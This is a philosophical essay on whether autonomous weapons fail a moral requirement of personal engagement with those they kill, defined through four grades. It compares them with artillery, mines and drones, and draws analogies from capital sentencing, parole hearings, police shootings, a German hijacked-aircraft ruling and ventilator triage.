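A soldier killed by a shell cannot demand an explanation, but other people can still hold his killers to account, so an officer who never addressed him may remain answerable for his death. It is harder to say what the officer must answer for. According to the reviewer, the moral community demands compliance with principles that free and rational people could accept, or at least could not reasonably reject, and Darwall says little about what those principles are. Deriving the engagement requirement from Darwall's theory would require showing that soldiers could reasonably insist on individual consideration before anyone killed them. It isn't obvious that they would insist, because they would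 gain some chance of mercy but would have to grant the same consideration to the enemy and might lose some of their own defences.

Darwall argues that anyone who makes a demand must presuppose that the other person is a free and rational agent who can accept it as legitimate, and is in that sense an equal. An officer who calls on the men in a trench to surrender makes such a demand, so he cannot consistently deny that they have any standing to make claims on him. But the reviewer asks why someone could not opt out of such dealings altogether. An army that never called for surrender and treated the enemy as an obstacle to clear would come close to doing so. If the reviewer's doubt is sound, Darwall has not shown that this army is making a mistake, however horrible its conduct.

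### Four grades of engagement

These writings support at least four different requirements. The least demanding, grade 1, is that a human intends the deaths of whoever fits a description, for reasons bearing on their liability to attack. The killer must know that people will die and must choose a description that picks out people who pose a threat. Nagel supports this when he separates combatants from others by what they do, without asking who each of them is. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, seem to read him similarly. They object to autonomous weapons on another ground, but they argue that an attack that avoided all civilian casualties could not breach Nagel's requirement. They add that autonomous weapons, unlike poison gas and napalm, need not be cruel to the people they hit. Grade 1 still rules out terror bombing, the shooting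 of hostages, and an attack on "all men of military age", because being a man of a certain age does not make anyone dangerous.

At grade 2, a human decides about this individual. The killer need not know the victim's name, but must have picked him out, perhaps on a screen or from a scout's report, and decided that he is to die. Nagel says that special principles about how to treat people call for attention to the particular people at whom we direct our acts. Anthony Pfaff, a retired US Army colonel who works on military ethics at the Army War College, develops this idea in *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2019). He draws on *Robots and respect* (2016), in which Sparrow reads Nagel as requiring an "interpersonal" relationship with the enemy. According to Pfaff, this relationship needs no communication, and the person attacked need not know that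 anyone may act against him. But the killer, he says, must act intentionally, know that he is affecting a person, and have reasons that take account of the respect owed to "that particular human being".

Those last words are ambiguous. If every soldier in the trench is owed the same respect, an officer could consider what is owed to all of them together, and grade 1 would be enough. If the words mean that someone must have considered this man, they express grade 2, which rules out every killing in which nobody had the victim in mind, however carefully the killer chose the description. But grade 2 takes little thought to satisfy. An officer who approved a list of fifty targets at five seconds each would have decided about every person on it.

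Grade 3 excludes that officer, or at least makes his compliance doubtful, because it requires the human to weigh the reasons in the individual target's case and to be able to spare that person. The human therefore needs time, information and the authority to hold fire. Pfaff provides the main support by comparing the killer to a judge. A judge can imagine being in the defendant's place, ask whether she would have done the same, and may discover a reason for leniency that nobody had listed in advance. A machine cannot do this, though it might apply the law to more data than any judge could. Pfaff's point is that a human can consider reasons *not* to harm someone, and can feel mercy even when killing would be permissible. He does not expect soldiers to negotiate with the people they are about to shoot. Grade 3 would rule out a killing by a sentry who recognised the man crossing a line but had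 orders to shoot everyone who crossed it, without exception.

Michael Walzer thinks mercy towards an enemy who is still fighting is admirable but not required. This doesn't quite defeat grade 3, because a soldier could be entitled to consideration without being entitled to live, just as a condemned prisoner may have a right that someone read his petition for mercy without having a right to mercy. But grade 3 still needs an argument that combatants have this entitlement, and Nagel doesn't provide one. His machine-gunner, with grenades landing around him, has no time to consider sparing anyone, and Nagel finds no fault with him.

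Pfaff ultimately argues that if autonomous weapons were more precise and never killed out of rage or fatigue, using them could show respect even though a machine made all the decisions. He borrows from the political philosopher Arthur Applbaum the idea that if a general principle sometimes benefits a person and never disadvantages him, those who follow it can be said to act for his sake. This argument is more persuasive for civilians than for the soldier in the trench. A tired rifleman might have missed the soldier and a merciful one might have let him live, so a policy of using the more accurate weapon could well disadvantage him.

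Grade 4 is the only reading that gives the victim a part to play, because he can know that he is being addressed and can answer. A police officer who shouts a warning and waits for a response before shooting comes close to meeting it. Nagel's demand that the victim be able to recognise the attitude behind the attack supports this grade, and so would Darwall's theory if it required actual address. Grade 4 would rule out ambushes, attacks on sleeping soldiers and most sniper shots. But an act can meet Grade 4 without meeting all the lower grades. A loudspeaker call for a whole trench to surrender gives each man a chance to answer, even if nobody has considered any of them individually.

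### Which grade Nagel supports

Much of Nagel's essay fits grade 1. The attacks he condemns are wrong because they strike the wrong people or do needless harm to legitimate targets. None is wrong merely because the attacker was far away or did not know his victim. Nagel also says that the procedures which show an attitude to someone "need not be addressed to the person directly". His example is surgery on a patient under anaesthetic, who cannot respond to the surgeon. The operation is still part of a course of treatment that a doctor can offer him face to face.

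Other passages point towards grade 4. Nagel requires that the victim be able to recognise the attitude, and he says that for absolutists no advantage can justify abandoning a "direct interpersonal response" to the people they deal with. He would also like the justification for an act to be one we could offer to the victim "specifically", not only to the world at large.

The surgery example can support either reading, because Nagel contrasts surgery with hostile treatment. Hostile treatment, he says, "is already addressed to a person", so it needs no relationship like that of doctor and patient to make it personal. He may mean that a properly directed attack automatically addresses its target, so the shot alone satisfies the principle. Or he may mean that an attacker, unlike a surgeon, cannot rely on an earlier conversation, so the attack must itself be something the victim can receive and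 understand. Someone told Nagel that on his view shooting at a person establishes an "I-thou relationship", a phrase usually associated with Martin Buber's account of genuine encounters between people. Nagel records the remark in a footnote without saying whether he accepts it.

Nagel's examples make the less demanding interpretation more plausible. The man with the grenades may die before he understands anything, and Nagel never suggests that the machine-gunner should wait for him to understand. "Able to recognize" can mean that if the man learned of the attack, he could see why someone had aimed it at him. A soldier who survived the shelling of his trench could easily see this, but a schoolteacher in Hiroshima could have found nothing about herself that made her a proper target. On this interpretation, Nagel and Darwall agree that the killer must stand in a relation to the victim that *would*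 hold up if put into words, even if no one ever says them.

The phrase "to him rather than just to the situation" is harder to fit into grade 1. A commander who orders an attack on armed persons in a fighting position might seem to be responding to a kind of situation, whoever is in it. A defender of grade 1 can reply that carrying a rifle and holding a trench are facts about the man, and are what make him a proper target. Nagel does not say whether someone must have noticed those facts in this man's case. His text therefore strongly supports grade 1 and leaves grade 2 open, while only a few phrases in it favour grade 4.

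In another footnote, Nagel considers where a more demanding interpretation could lead. He wonders whether modern war has become too impersonal and large-scale to be an acceptable form of hostility between people. If it has, he says, absolutism would in practice mean pacifism. He does not pursue that conclusion, and he doubts its assumption that a technology dictates how people use it.

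## Whether accepted weapons already fail the requirement

Armies have long killed people whom nobody on their own side had seen or thought about. Few philosophers consider shelling a trench wrong for that reason. The accepted-weapons objection is that if the lack of personal engagement does not make artillery wrong, it cannot make autonomous weapons wrong either.

### The objection and Sparrow's concession

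Sparrow claimed that autonomous weapons differ from accepted ones because they fail to transmit respect for enemy combatants, or transmit disrespect. In a 2016 reply, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves call this difference "illusory". They argue that cruise missiles and ordinary artillery transmit no more respect than autonomous weapons do, so respect cannot be what makes autonomous weapons worse. Their argument assumes that artillery is acceptable and does not try to show that artillery, or anything else, treats an enemy well.

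Sparrow made much of the case against his own view in the article that Jenkins and Purves were answering. He describes an officer who launches a cruise missile at a set of coordinates 1,000 kilometres away and almost certainly does not know whom she is about to kill. Mines are a stronger example, because they kill anyone who triggers them. When a soldier lays a mine, there is not yet any fact about who its victims will be, so Sparrow calls their identity "actually indeterminate and not merely contingently unknown". He concedes that if the missile officer and the minelayer can stand in a relationship of respect to their victims, it is not clear why a commander who releases an autonomous weapon could not. The concession applies only if the weapon is the commander's tool and not itself the killer.

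A cruder version of the comparison considers only the warhead's effect. A Hellfire missile does the same thing to a human body whether it comes from a crewed helicopter, a remotely piloted aircraft or an autonomous one. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military technology, has argued along these lines that machines do not introduce a new way to die. In The Strategy Bridge, Pfaff agrees but replies that the worry was always about the respect moral agents owe one another, not the manner of death. Sparrow adds that anyone who regards the robot as the commander's means of killing has to judge the whole robot as a means, not just its missile. Both replies are sound, but neither helps against Jenkins and Purves, who compare how the killers relate to their victims.

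### The four killings compared

The four grades of engagement allow a more exact comparison. The table applies them to the soldier in the trench.

| How he dies | Grade 1: a human intends the deaths of whoever fits a description, for reasons bearing on liability | Grade 2: a human decides about this individual | Grade 3: that human weighs his case and could spare him | Grade 4: he can know himself addressed and can answer |
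|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Rifleman | Yes | Yes | Possibly, in a few seconds | No |
| (b) Artillery | Yes | No | No | No |
| (c) Remotely piloted aircraft | Yes | Yes | Possibly, if the crew may hold fire | No |
| (d) Autonomous weapon | Yes | No | No | No |

Artillery and the autonomous weapon have identical rows because neither the officer nor the commander thought about this soldier. The aircraft crew reaches the same grade as the rifleman, despite being farther away. Nobody reaches grade 4, which the rifleman could have reached only by calling out before he fired.

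Some mines do worse than all four. A mine on a road that farmers and soldiers share kills people for being there, which has no bearing on whether they are liable to attack, so it fails even grade 1. Skerker and colleagues think a sophisticated autonomous weapon could attack people for what they chose to do and not for being in a certain area, which a pressure plate cannot do.

### What each grade would forbid

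A defender of the engagement requirement must therefore either permit the killing in (d) or forbid the one in (b) as well. Grade 1 is plausible and rules out massacres, but the killing in (d) satisfies it. Grades 2 and 3 forbid both (b) and (d). Grade 4 forbids all four killings, including the rifleman's.

How much this matters depends on how much of the killing in war resembles (b). In the First World War it was probably more than half. Mitchell and Smith's official medical history, *Casualties and Medical Statistics of the Great War* (1931), covers a sample of more than 200,000 British wounded. Shells and mortar bombs caused about 59 per cent of the injuries and bullets about 39 per cent. *Putting Medical Boots on the Ground* (Epstein and colleagues, 2023) attributes more than 70 per cent of Ukrainian combat casualties in the early part of the war in Ukraine to Russian artillery and rockets.

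These figures are only a rough guide to how often someone decided to kill people he had not picked out. Artillery crews also fire at vehicles, or to keep enemy soldiers under cover. But machine-gunners often sweep a stretch of ground without aiming at anyone in particular, so some of the bullet wounds should be counted with the shell wounds.

In March 2025, Roman Kostenko, a member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, told the New York Times that drones were causing about 70 per cent of casualties on both sides in the war in Ukraine. Pilots steered most small attack drones at that time through an onboard camera, and a pilot who follows one man across a field has certainly decided about that man. The two estimates for Ukraine come from different people and cover different groups, so they do not establish a precise trend. But much less of the fighting there probably failed grade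 2 in 2025 than would have in 2022. The claim that a demanding requirement would outlaw most killing in modern war is therefore less safe now than it was for 1916.

The dilemma remains, though, because armies still use artillery as an ordinary weapon against people they cannot see. Anyone who wants a requirement stronger than grade 1 has to condemn that practice or distinguish it from (d).

### Condemning the older weapons too

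Condemning artillery too is at least consistent with the requirement. Generations of military use would not by itself make artillery acceptable, and Jenkins and Purves's argument depends on the premise that it is. Sparrow himself warns that the comparison may not favour autonomous weapons. He says people often feel uneasy about anonymous killing at long range, and perhaps especially about landmines and improvised bombs, so pointing out the likeness may only make them more uncomfortable with familiar weapons.

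The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines looks like evidence of this unease. It bans mines that go off because of a person's presence, proximity or contact, but not mines that a soldier sets off by command when he sees an enemy coming. Even if the explosive is the same, the treaty permits it when a human decides the moment of the killing, much as grade 2 would suggest.

But the distinction can also be explained more simply as a way to protect civilians. A soldier who detonates a mine with a switch can see that the person on the path is a child, and he takes the switch with him when the war ends. A mine set off by its victim may kill someone decades later. The treaty's preamble refers to the civilians, especially children, whom mines kill and maim, but not to any insult to enemy soldiers. The treaty is therefore good evidence that people object to killing civilians, but only weak evidence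 that they think a soldier is owed personal engagement. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left it between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat from Russia, so their governments evidently think that military need can outweigh whatever is wrong with mines.

Opposition to artillery as such is much rarer, and no treaty forbids shelling soldiers in a trench with ordinary high explosive. Someone who condemns it anyway has to say how serious the wrong is. If nothing can justify it, a country under invasion may not shell the invaders unless it has picked them out one by one, which comes close to the pacifism that Nagel thought his own view might imply. If it is a pro tanto wrong, the defence of a city may outweigh it, but then the wrong of the killing in (d) could be outweighed too. Condemning artillery as well avoids the accepted-weapons objection, but it gives no reason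 to ban autonomous weapons while keeping howitzers.

### Weapons that are evil in themselves

In his rejoinder to Jenkins and Purves, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), Sparrow defends the idea that some weapons are *mala in se*, or evil in themselves, whatever good they might do. If autonomous weapons belong in this class, their likeness to poison gas matters more than their likeness to artillery.

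Philosophers often explain why some weapons are classed as evil by saying that they can never satisfy distinction or proportionality. Sparrow objects that whether a weapon satisfies these principles depends largely on where an army uses it. Anti-personnel mines, for example, can protect a fixed installation from inside a marked field fenced off from civilians. He also argues that if a weapon were evil only because it broke these principles, they would already forbid it, so a separate class would add nothing. He finds it more persuasive to say that some weapons cause disproportionate suffering, but he thinks this explanation also fails once we look honestly at the suffering that permitted weapons cause.

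His own explanation, as Skerker and colleagues report it, is that such weapons fail to acknowledge the humanity of the people they target and increase the horror of war. He also thinks that Jenkins and Purves are wrong to consider only the civilians whom accurate machines might spare. Skerker and colleagues are not convinced, because the usual examples of evil means, such as poison gas and starvation, are all cruel to their victims, and autonomous weapons need not be.

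This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the existing list of forbidden weapons supports adding autonomous ones. Sparrow is right, however, that cruelty does not explain the list very well. Explosive shells are permitted, although a splinter can leave a man to bleed to death over several hours. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who had fought in the First World War, argued in *Callinicus* (1925) that gas was more humane than high explosive, and states banned its use in war the same year. Something besides a comparison of suffering seems to have influenced them, though it may have been fear of what gas would do to cities.

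Even so, Sparrow would have to show that failing to acknowledge people's humanity explains the list better. He would also have to explain how killing men with an artillery shell acknowledges their humanity, which Jenkins and Purves deny it does. His best argument is about what people generally take the use of such machines to express, and it does not need the engagement requirement. In a note to the rejoinder, he suggests that it would be more careful to say that using an evil weapon would be "a moral tragedy even if it saves lives". He does not claim that such a weapon is forbidden however many lives are at stake.

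### Unknown and undetermined victims

Sparrow's remark about mines suggests a way to distinguish artillery from autonomous weapons. When the officer in (b) gives his order, particular men are already in the trench, although he does not know who they are. The victims in (d) are more like those of a mine. At the moment of release, soldiers could still enter or leave the area, and nothing yet determined which of them the weapon would find in the next three hours. If killing undetermined people were disrespectful in a way that killing unknown people is not, we could condemn mines and autonomous weapons but not artillery, a result many campaigners would welcome.

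However, the distinction between undetermined and unknown victims does not consistently separate autonomous weapons from accepted ones. An artillery officer can order at noon that his guns shell a crossroads at midnight, when anyone might be there, so his victims are undetermined when he gives the order. A commander can release an autonomous weapon against ten men in a bunker with one exit, and these victims are already determined even if he doesn't know who they are.

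It is also hard to see why the distinction should matter to respect. We can evidently respect or wrong people whose identity is still open when we act. An engineer who designs a bridge takes care for whoever will cross it, including people not yet born, and someone who poisons a well wrongs whoever drinks from it. The soldier in (d) may complain that nobody considered him, but so can the soldier in (b), and it would not comfort him to learn that he had been in the trench when the officer gave the order. Jenkins and Purves suggest in a note that undetermined victims mainly raise a different worry, that nobody will be responsible for the deaths. That worry needs its own argument, since a man who lays a mine is plainly responsible for what it does.

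*Crimes of Dispassion* proposes another difference in kind, arguing that killing with autonomous weapons is inherently systematic. It says that everyone involved, from the commander to the target, becomes part of a technical process, which encourages the killers to value their targets less and weakens their own moral agency. This may well happen, but it is a tendency among those who use the weapons, which would need evidence and might not be present in every case. Artillery has the same tendency. A staff officer in 1916 who divided a map into squares and allotted shells to each was also killing systematically.

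Skerker and colleagues offer a difference that does separate (d) from long-range weapons. A missile officer on a submarine never sees the people she kills, but she chooses the target herself and can understand what it means to take a life. A sophisticated autonomous weapon chooses targets without understanding anything. They concede that a simple autonomous weapon is only a means by which a human kills, so their argument would count only against sophisticated ones. It also depends on the claim that a sophisticated weapon takes over the choice from the commander.

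Complexity might also matter because it can leave users unsure what a weapon is responding to. Sparrow puts anti-personnel mines at one end of a spectrum of autonomy, and restricts his own definition to weapons so complex that some uncertainty remains about what they will attack, and why, even when they work perfectly. A minelayer knows exactly what sets off his mine, but a commander who relies on image-recognition software may not know which features it responds to. Suppose he intends to kill armed soldiers in enemy uniform, but the software responds to the shape of a helmet. Even if the people it kills are all armed soldiers, his description did not select them. This is a problem even at grade 1, and artillery does not share it. But it arises only with weapons that nobody understands well enough, and a weapon that matched targets to a simple, tested description would avoid it.

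### Engagement as a matter of degree

The remaining difference between (b) and (d) is that the officer judged the killing more closely than the commander, who did not decide where or when it would happen. Perhaps engagement comes in degrees, and the commander engaged too little.

Treating engagement as a matter of degree fits existing weapons, which do not divide neatly into two groups. Sparrow noted in *Killer Robots* (2007) that cruise missiles and torpedoes had long had very limited autonomy in how they approached their targets, and that this autonomy was increasing. In an interview with Ethics & International Affairs, he said that some cruise missiles could already determine, within limits, which of a list of targets to strike. Thinking in degrees also helps explain why mines trouble people more than artillery does, since a mine may go off years after it is laid, while a shell lands within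 minutes of the order.

Closer judgement does more than reduce mistakes. It still bears on respect when the weapon is accurate, because an accurate weapon can kill a lawful target for no purpose. Suppose that at ten o'clock the commander's side gives up its plan to take the trench. The soldier is still a combatant and liable to attack, but his death at eleven achieves nothing. An officer who has to choose the moment of each strike will normally ask whether the trench is still worth the lives in it. The commander in (d) asked that once, before he turned to other work. Leaving a weapon to kill people after the reason for killing them has gone is a failure of recognition respect. The commander could have recalled the weapon at ten if he had kept watch and had a radio link to it. The Russian drones that McAuliffe describes have no such link.

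This seems the strongest of the replies that try to separate autonomous weapons from artillery, but it supports limiting the use of autonomous weapons, not banning them all. It is a reason not to use them over large areas, for long periods, with vague target descriptions, or when nobody can call them back. It gives little reason to object to a commander who releases an autonomous weapon over this one trench, for two minutes, just after hearing that enemy infantry hold it. He would have judged the killing about as closely as the officer in (b), and more closely than a gunner who fires at a crossroads at midnight on an order given at noon.

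## Where law and medicine require personal engagement, and where they avoid it

Armies seldom have to explain how closely someone must consider a person before killing him, but courts, police forces and hospitals do, and their answers differ. American courts may not pass a death sentence until someone has considered the individual defendant. Many hospital plans, by contrast, keep the doctor who knows a dying patient out of the decision about who gets the last ventilator. These practices can't settle what morality requires, because laws and guidelines may be mistaken. But the people who wrote them had time to think about what respect requires, and they often gave reasons that we can test against the case of the soldier in the trench.

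### Sentencing to death

In 1974 a North Carolina court convicted James Woodson of first-degree murder for his part in a robbery. According to the encyclopedia entry *Woodson v. North Carolina 1976*, he sat in the car while another man, Waxton, shot a shop assistant dead. State law made the death sentence automatic, so both men received it. Two accomplices, one of whom had carried money out of the shop, pleaded guilty to lesser crimes in exchange for their testimony.

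The US Supreme Court set the death sentences aside by five votes to four. Two of the five, Justices Brennan and Marshall, thought the death penalty unconstitutional in every case, so the reasoning about automatic sentences comes from Justices Stewart, Powell and Stevens. They argued that American legislatures and juries had turned against such sentences long ago, and that laws requiring them merely hid the jury's discretion, because jurors who thought death too harsh would acquit people they knew to be guilty.

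The three justices' remaining argument was that the North Carolina law treated everyone convicted as "members of a faceless, undifferentiated mass", because nothing about a murderer's character, past or part in the crime could affect his sentence. They held that respect for humanity, which they saw as the basis of the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishments, requires the court to consider the individual before it imposes death. They regarded this as only good policy for lesser penalties, but as a constitutional requirement for death because death is final.

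Opponents of autonomous weapons could say much the same about the killing in (d). Like the North Carolina law, the commander's target description condemns anyone who fits it, and nobody asks anything further.

In *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a defendant facing the death penalty may offer almost anything about his character, his record or the crime at his sentencing hearing as a reason to spare him. His lawyer may describe a violent childhood, a mental illness or a minor role like Woodson's, and his relatives may testify. The jury can then choose a prison sentence. The hearing involves engagement at grade 3, because people weigh the reasons in his case and could spare him, and at grade 4, because he knows what they are deciding and can answer.

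It is less clear whether the hearing matters because it respects the defendant or because it leads to the right sentence. Stewart and colleagues cited data showing that juries with a choice generally imposed death in fewer than 20 per cent of capital murder convictions, so the law that made death automatic condemned many people whom most juries would have spared. The justices also wrote that because death is final, deciding whether it is the appropriate punishment requires greater reliability. Both points would have been much weaker if everyone convicted of first-degree murder had deserved to die.

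A footnote to their opinion supports the other interpretation. They declined to decide whether death would have been an excessive punishment for Woodson, because the procedure alone invalidated his sentence. So on their view a death sentence can be wrongful even if a jury that had heard everything would have imposed it. The ruling spared Woodson and 120 others on death row, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Subject of Famous Supreme Court Decision Has Made a New Life*, and he left prison in 1993.

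Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, found this illogical. The trial had been fair, Woodson's guilt was established, and the three justices themselves accepted that death was not a cruel punishment for murder. He thought the finality of death was a reason for especially careful fact-finding, but he did not see how it created a right to individual sentencing. People who reject the dignity objection make a similar argument about war, that if a soldier is liable to attack, the way someone selected him cannot wrong him. The three justices replied that a penalty may be permissible for murder without being appropriate for every murderer. This is a good reply in criminal law, where guilt comes in degrees. It supports the dignity objection in war only if something that distinguishes the soldier from those beside him could make it wrong to kill him.

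### The dignity case for a hearing

A British parole case separates respect from accuracy more clearly. In *Osborn v The Parole Board* (2013), the UK Supreme Court considered the cases of three prisoners. After one of its members read their papers, the board had refused to release them or to recommend them for an open prison. One, Booth, had received a life sentence in 1981 with a minimum term of six and a half years and was still in custody. All three asked to appear in person. The UKSC Blog reports that the board refused because it thought a hearing could not possibly change its decision.

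The Court ruled unanimously that the board had acted unfairly. It accepted that hearings help the board to assess risk, but held that they also serve a prisoner's legitimate interest in taking part in a decision with important implications for him. That interest is separate from his chance of release. To get a hearing, he does not have to show that the decision on paper was wrong, "or even that it may have been wrong", according to a passage quoted in the later case *Daniel Brockie, R (on the application of) v The Parole Board*.

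In his *Osborn* judgment, Lord Reed took his explanation partly from Jeremy Waldron, whose account of dignity as a high rank for everyone seemed to require a hearing. Waldron points out that applying a rule to a human being is unlike deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a ramshackle house, because a human being has a point of view on what he has done and can explain himself. Deciding his fate without listening ignores that ability, which is disrespectful even if listening would have changed nothing. Lord Bingham had reasoned similarly in *Reyes v The Queen* (2002), an appeal from Belize against an automatic death sentence. He thought that a court denies an offender's basic humanity if it gives him no chance to argue against his own execution.

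The UK Supreme Court's recognition of the prisoner's interest in taking part is the best legal support for the engagement requirement, but it applies only "where he has something useful to contribute". This condition is sensible, because a hearing with nothing to discuss would be a formality, and holding one after the judges had made up their minds would also be insulting. The decision must still be open, and the person must have something relevant to say, even if it probably won't succeed.

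Some reasons for hearings also don't apply to a man whom the decision will kill at once. Administrative Law Matters' *The Basis of Fairness in Administrative Law* quotes the judgment on the frustration, anger and despair of prisoners who think the board's procedures are unfair, and on the damage this may do to their rehabilitation. The soldier in (d) will die too soon to feel any such resentment, so only the claim about respect could apply to him, and only if he could have said something useful.

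### Shooting by the police

The police sometimes have to kill without holding a hearing. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, force that kills someone must be "no more than absolutely necessary" for one of a few purposes, such as defending people from unlawful violence. The leading case is *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995). In March 1988, soldiers from the SAS, a British special forces regiment, were helping the Gibraltar police stop a bombing by the Irish Republican Army (IRA) when they shot three IRA members dead in the street. The soldiers' superiors had told them that a bomb was already in a parked car and that any of the three could set it off by pressing a button. In fact, the three were unarmed and carried no detonator, and the car contained no bomb, although the authorities later found a large quantity of explosives in Spain.

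The European Court of Human Rights ruled by ten votes to nine that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life of three suspects whom soldiers shot dead in Gibraltar. It blamed the people who had planned and controlled the operation, because they had let the suspects enter Gibraltar, passed on guesses to the soldiers as certainties, and relied on men trained to keep firing until a suspect was dead. It did not blame the soldiers, who honestly believed, on the information they had, that they had to shoot. The Court refused the families damages because the three had intended to plant a bomb. It evidently thought that careless planning could violate the right to life even of people engaged in a murderous plot.

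The judgment implies grade 3. Someone must judge that this person, at this moment, poses a threat that only lethal force will stop, and must be able to hold fire if the threat passes. The Court's criticism of "automatic recourse to lethal force" makes sense only if the person shooting is supposed to keep judging the threat. Belonging to the IRA, even to a unit on a bombing mission, was not enough to make someone a lawful target.

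Police rules also approach grade 4. The United Nations principles on police use of firearms, adopted in 1990, require officers to identify themselves and give a clear warning, with time for the suspect to respond. But officers may omit the warning if it would put them unduly at risk, or put others at risk of death or serious harm. This exception would be odd if respect always required a warning. The more natural explanation is that a warning gives the suspect a chance to make the shooting unnecessary, and police may omit it when giving that chance would be too dangerous.

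*McCann* also shows that a shooter's personal engagement with the target guarantees little. The soldiers were close enough to see the suspects' hands, and each decided to fire at a particular person. The suspects still died because other people had given the soldiers false information. So the police standard demands individual judgement mainly because the killing can be justified only by facts about the individual, and someone has to get those facts right.

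This standard would forbid all four killings in the trench example. The soldier is sitting down, and nothing suggests that he is about to shoot anyone. A police marksman could not lawfully kill him, even after watching him all morning. Anyone who relies on the police standard to condemn (d) must also condemn the rifleman in (a), or explain why the rifleman's attention justifies a killing that was not necessary.

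### The hijacked aircraft

The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) is probably the best-known decision that connects killing by the state with dignity. Germany passed an Aviation Security Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a 2003 incident in which a confused man in a stolen light aircraft threatened to crash into a Frankfurt tower. Section 14(3) allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that someone intended to use to kill people, if nothing else could avert the danger. Six people who often flew challenged the provision, and the Court declared it void.

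The Court applied what German lawyers call the object formula, under which the state must not turn a person into a mere object. Public authorities may not fundamentally call into question anyone's standing as a subject by failing to respect the worth that every human being has. The Court held that nobody can lose this worth, but that others can violate the right to respect that comes from it. The passengers on a hijacked airliner are already helpless in the hijackers' hands. If the state then shoots the plane down to save people on the ground, it decides unilaterally about the passengers' lives and so it too treats them as objects.

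Two features of the judgment suggest that the wrong lay in sacrificing innocent people, not in a lack of engagement. Opponents of autonomous weapons may still find the judgment's language attractive, since the soldier in (d) is also helpless against a decision he has no part in.

Section 14(3) already required a good deal of engagement. The armed forces first had to observe the aircraft and try to warn and reroute it. They could then force it to land or fire warning shots, as long as such measures might still work. Only the defence minister, or the cabinet member standing in for him, could order them to shoot it down. A conscientious minister might have read the passenger list and agonised over every name. None of this could have made the law constitutional, because the state would still have been deliberately killing innocent passengers.

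The Court also found that shooting down an aircraft with only the attackers on board would not violate their dignity. It reasoned that holding people accountable for what they have freely chosen to do treats them as subjects. It did not require the minister to know who they were. Lepsius, writing in the *German Law Journal*, likewise summarises the decision as a ban on deliberately causing the death of innocent people.

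Engagement still plays a part in the second case. The Court noted that people wrongly suspected of planning an attack could easily show they were harmless by turning away or landing when challenged. Real attackers could save themselves at any time by giving up their plan, which in the Court's view made the interference with their right to life less grave. The attackers' ability to respond to a warning therefore helped to justify killing them, although it mattered because it gave them control over what happened.

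The soldier in the trench falls between these two groups. He is not an innocent bystander, but a conscript has not freely chosen to attack anyone as a hijacker has, so the Court's reason for allowing the state to kill hijackers fits him poorly. The judges did not have to address this because their ruling concerned the use of the armed forces outside a state of war.

Another part of the judgment may be more useful to someone defending the dignity objection. The government's supporters argued that the passengers were doomed anyway, and the Court replied that their dignity had the same protection however little time they had left. If a critic points out that a rifle bullet would have killed the soldier just as surely, the defender can similarly reply that the fact that a death was coming anyway does not by itself excuse how someone caused it.

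### Scarce ventilators

Individual attention can also allow favouritism. Four years before *Woodson*, in *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the US Supreme Court set aside death sentences imposed by juries that were free to consider each defendant but had no standards for choosing among them. Justice Brennan wrote, in an extract reprinted by Oxford University Press (2013), that a state must respect people's "intrinsic worth as human beings" even when it punishes them. He took this to rule out arbitrary punishment, and a jury's personal attention to the defendant would not have met that objection.

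Hospitals have an even stronger reason to worry about favouritism. In the early 1960s, when Seattle had too few kidney machines, a committee of mainly lay people chose which patients would live. Its members considered income, marriage, education and churchgoing, among other things. They weighed each person's case and could have saved any one of them, so in a sense they met grade 3. Many people were appalled when *Life* magazine described the process in 1962, because the committee was ranking patients by their supposed value to society.

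Later guidelines for rationing ventilators try to prevent this. Under New York's, which a state task force published in 2015 for an influenza pandemic, the bedside doctor supplies clinical data, and a separate triage officer or committee sets each patient's priority by the chance of surviving the acute illness. If there are too few ventilators for patients with the same priority, the guidelines call for a random choice. A model policy from the University of Pittsburgh, which many American hospitals used in 2020, also gives the decision to a separate team, partly to keep it objective and partly to spare doctors a conflict of loyalties.

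The bedside doctor has met the patient and perhaps talked to his family, so on a demanding reading of the engagement requirement, she is the best person to decide. The guidelines exclude her from the decision for much the same reason. She owes her patient loyalty, and she might give a machine to a patient with a persuasive family or a pleasant manner when an unconscious stranger needed it more. The stranger has an equal right to respect, and an impersonal rule protects that right better.

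Defenders of the engagement requirement have two replies. The first is that triage is not killing. A hospital that gives its last ventilator to someone else leaves a patient to his disease, much as Nagel's rescuer leaves a man in the fire. This difference is real, but it is less clear when the hospital takes a ventilator away from a patient already using it, as the New York guidelines sometimes allow. The second is that the guidelines preserve engagement by leaving it to the bedside doctor, who is free to comfort her patient and argue for him because she does not have to choose between him and the others. The soldier in (d) has nobody to comfort him or argue for him.

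Both replies are fair, but neither establishes that a decision-maker must engage personally. If the guidelines are right, a decision-maker can respect people by refusing to learn much about them.

The guidelines still rely on individual facts. In 2020, disability groups objected to plans that gave low priority to whole categories of people. Alabama withdrew older criteria that had named severe intellectual disability as a possible reason to withhold a ventilator, after a federal civil rights office took up a complaint. In England, the health guidance body NICE revised its advice within days to have doctors assess people with learning disabilities or autism individually instead of applying a general frailty scale. Neither change required the triage officer to hear patients plead their case. The complaint was that a crude category had replaced the medical facts about them, and an accurate assessment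 by a stranger would answer it.

### Soldiers targeted by status

In all these practices, someone has to consider the individual when facts about him determine what may be done to him. Whether he must also be heard depends on the kind of facts. A murderer can explain his motives and his past better than anyone else, so a court that wants to know about them has reason to listen to him. Doctors can measure a patient's blood oxygen without his help. Police officers need to know what a suspect is about to do, and a shouted warning is sometimes the quickest way to find out. Respect also gives a person a claim to be heard when he has something relevant to say, as *Osborn* shows, but not otherwise.

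In war, very few facts about an enemy soldier affect whether the law allows him to be attacked. He is a target because he belongs to the enemy's armed forces, whether he volunteered or was conscripted, and however well he shoots. The exceptions include surrender, disabling wounds, and service as a medic or chaplain. So if engagement is owed only where individual facts matter, a soldier is entitled to have his attackers take these exceptions into account, but not to have anyone weigh his character or ask whether he deserves to die.

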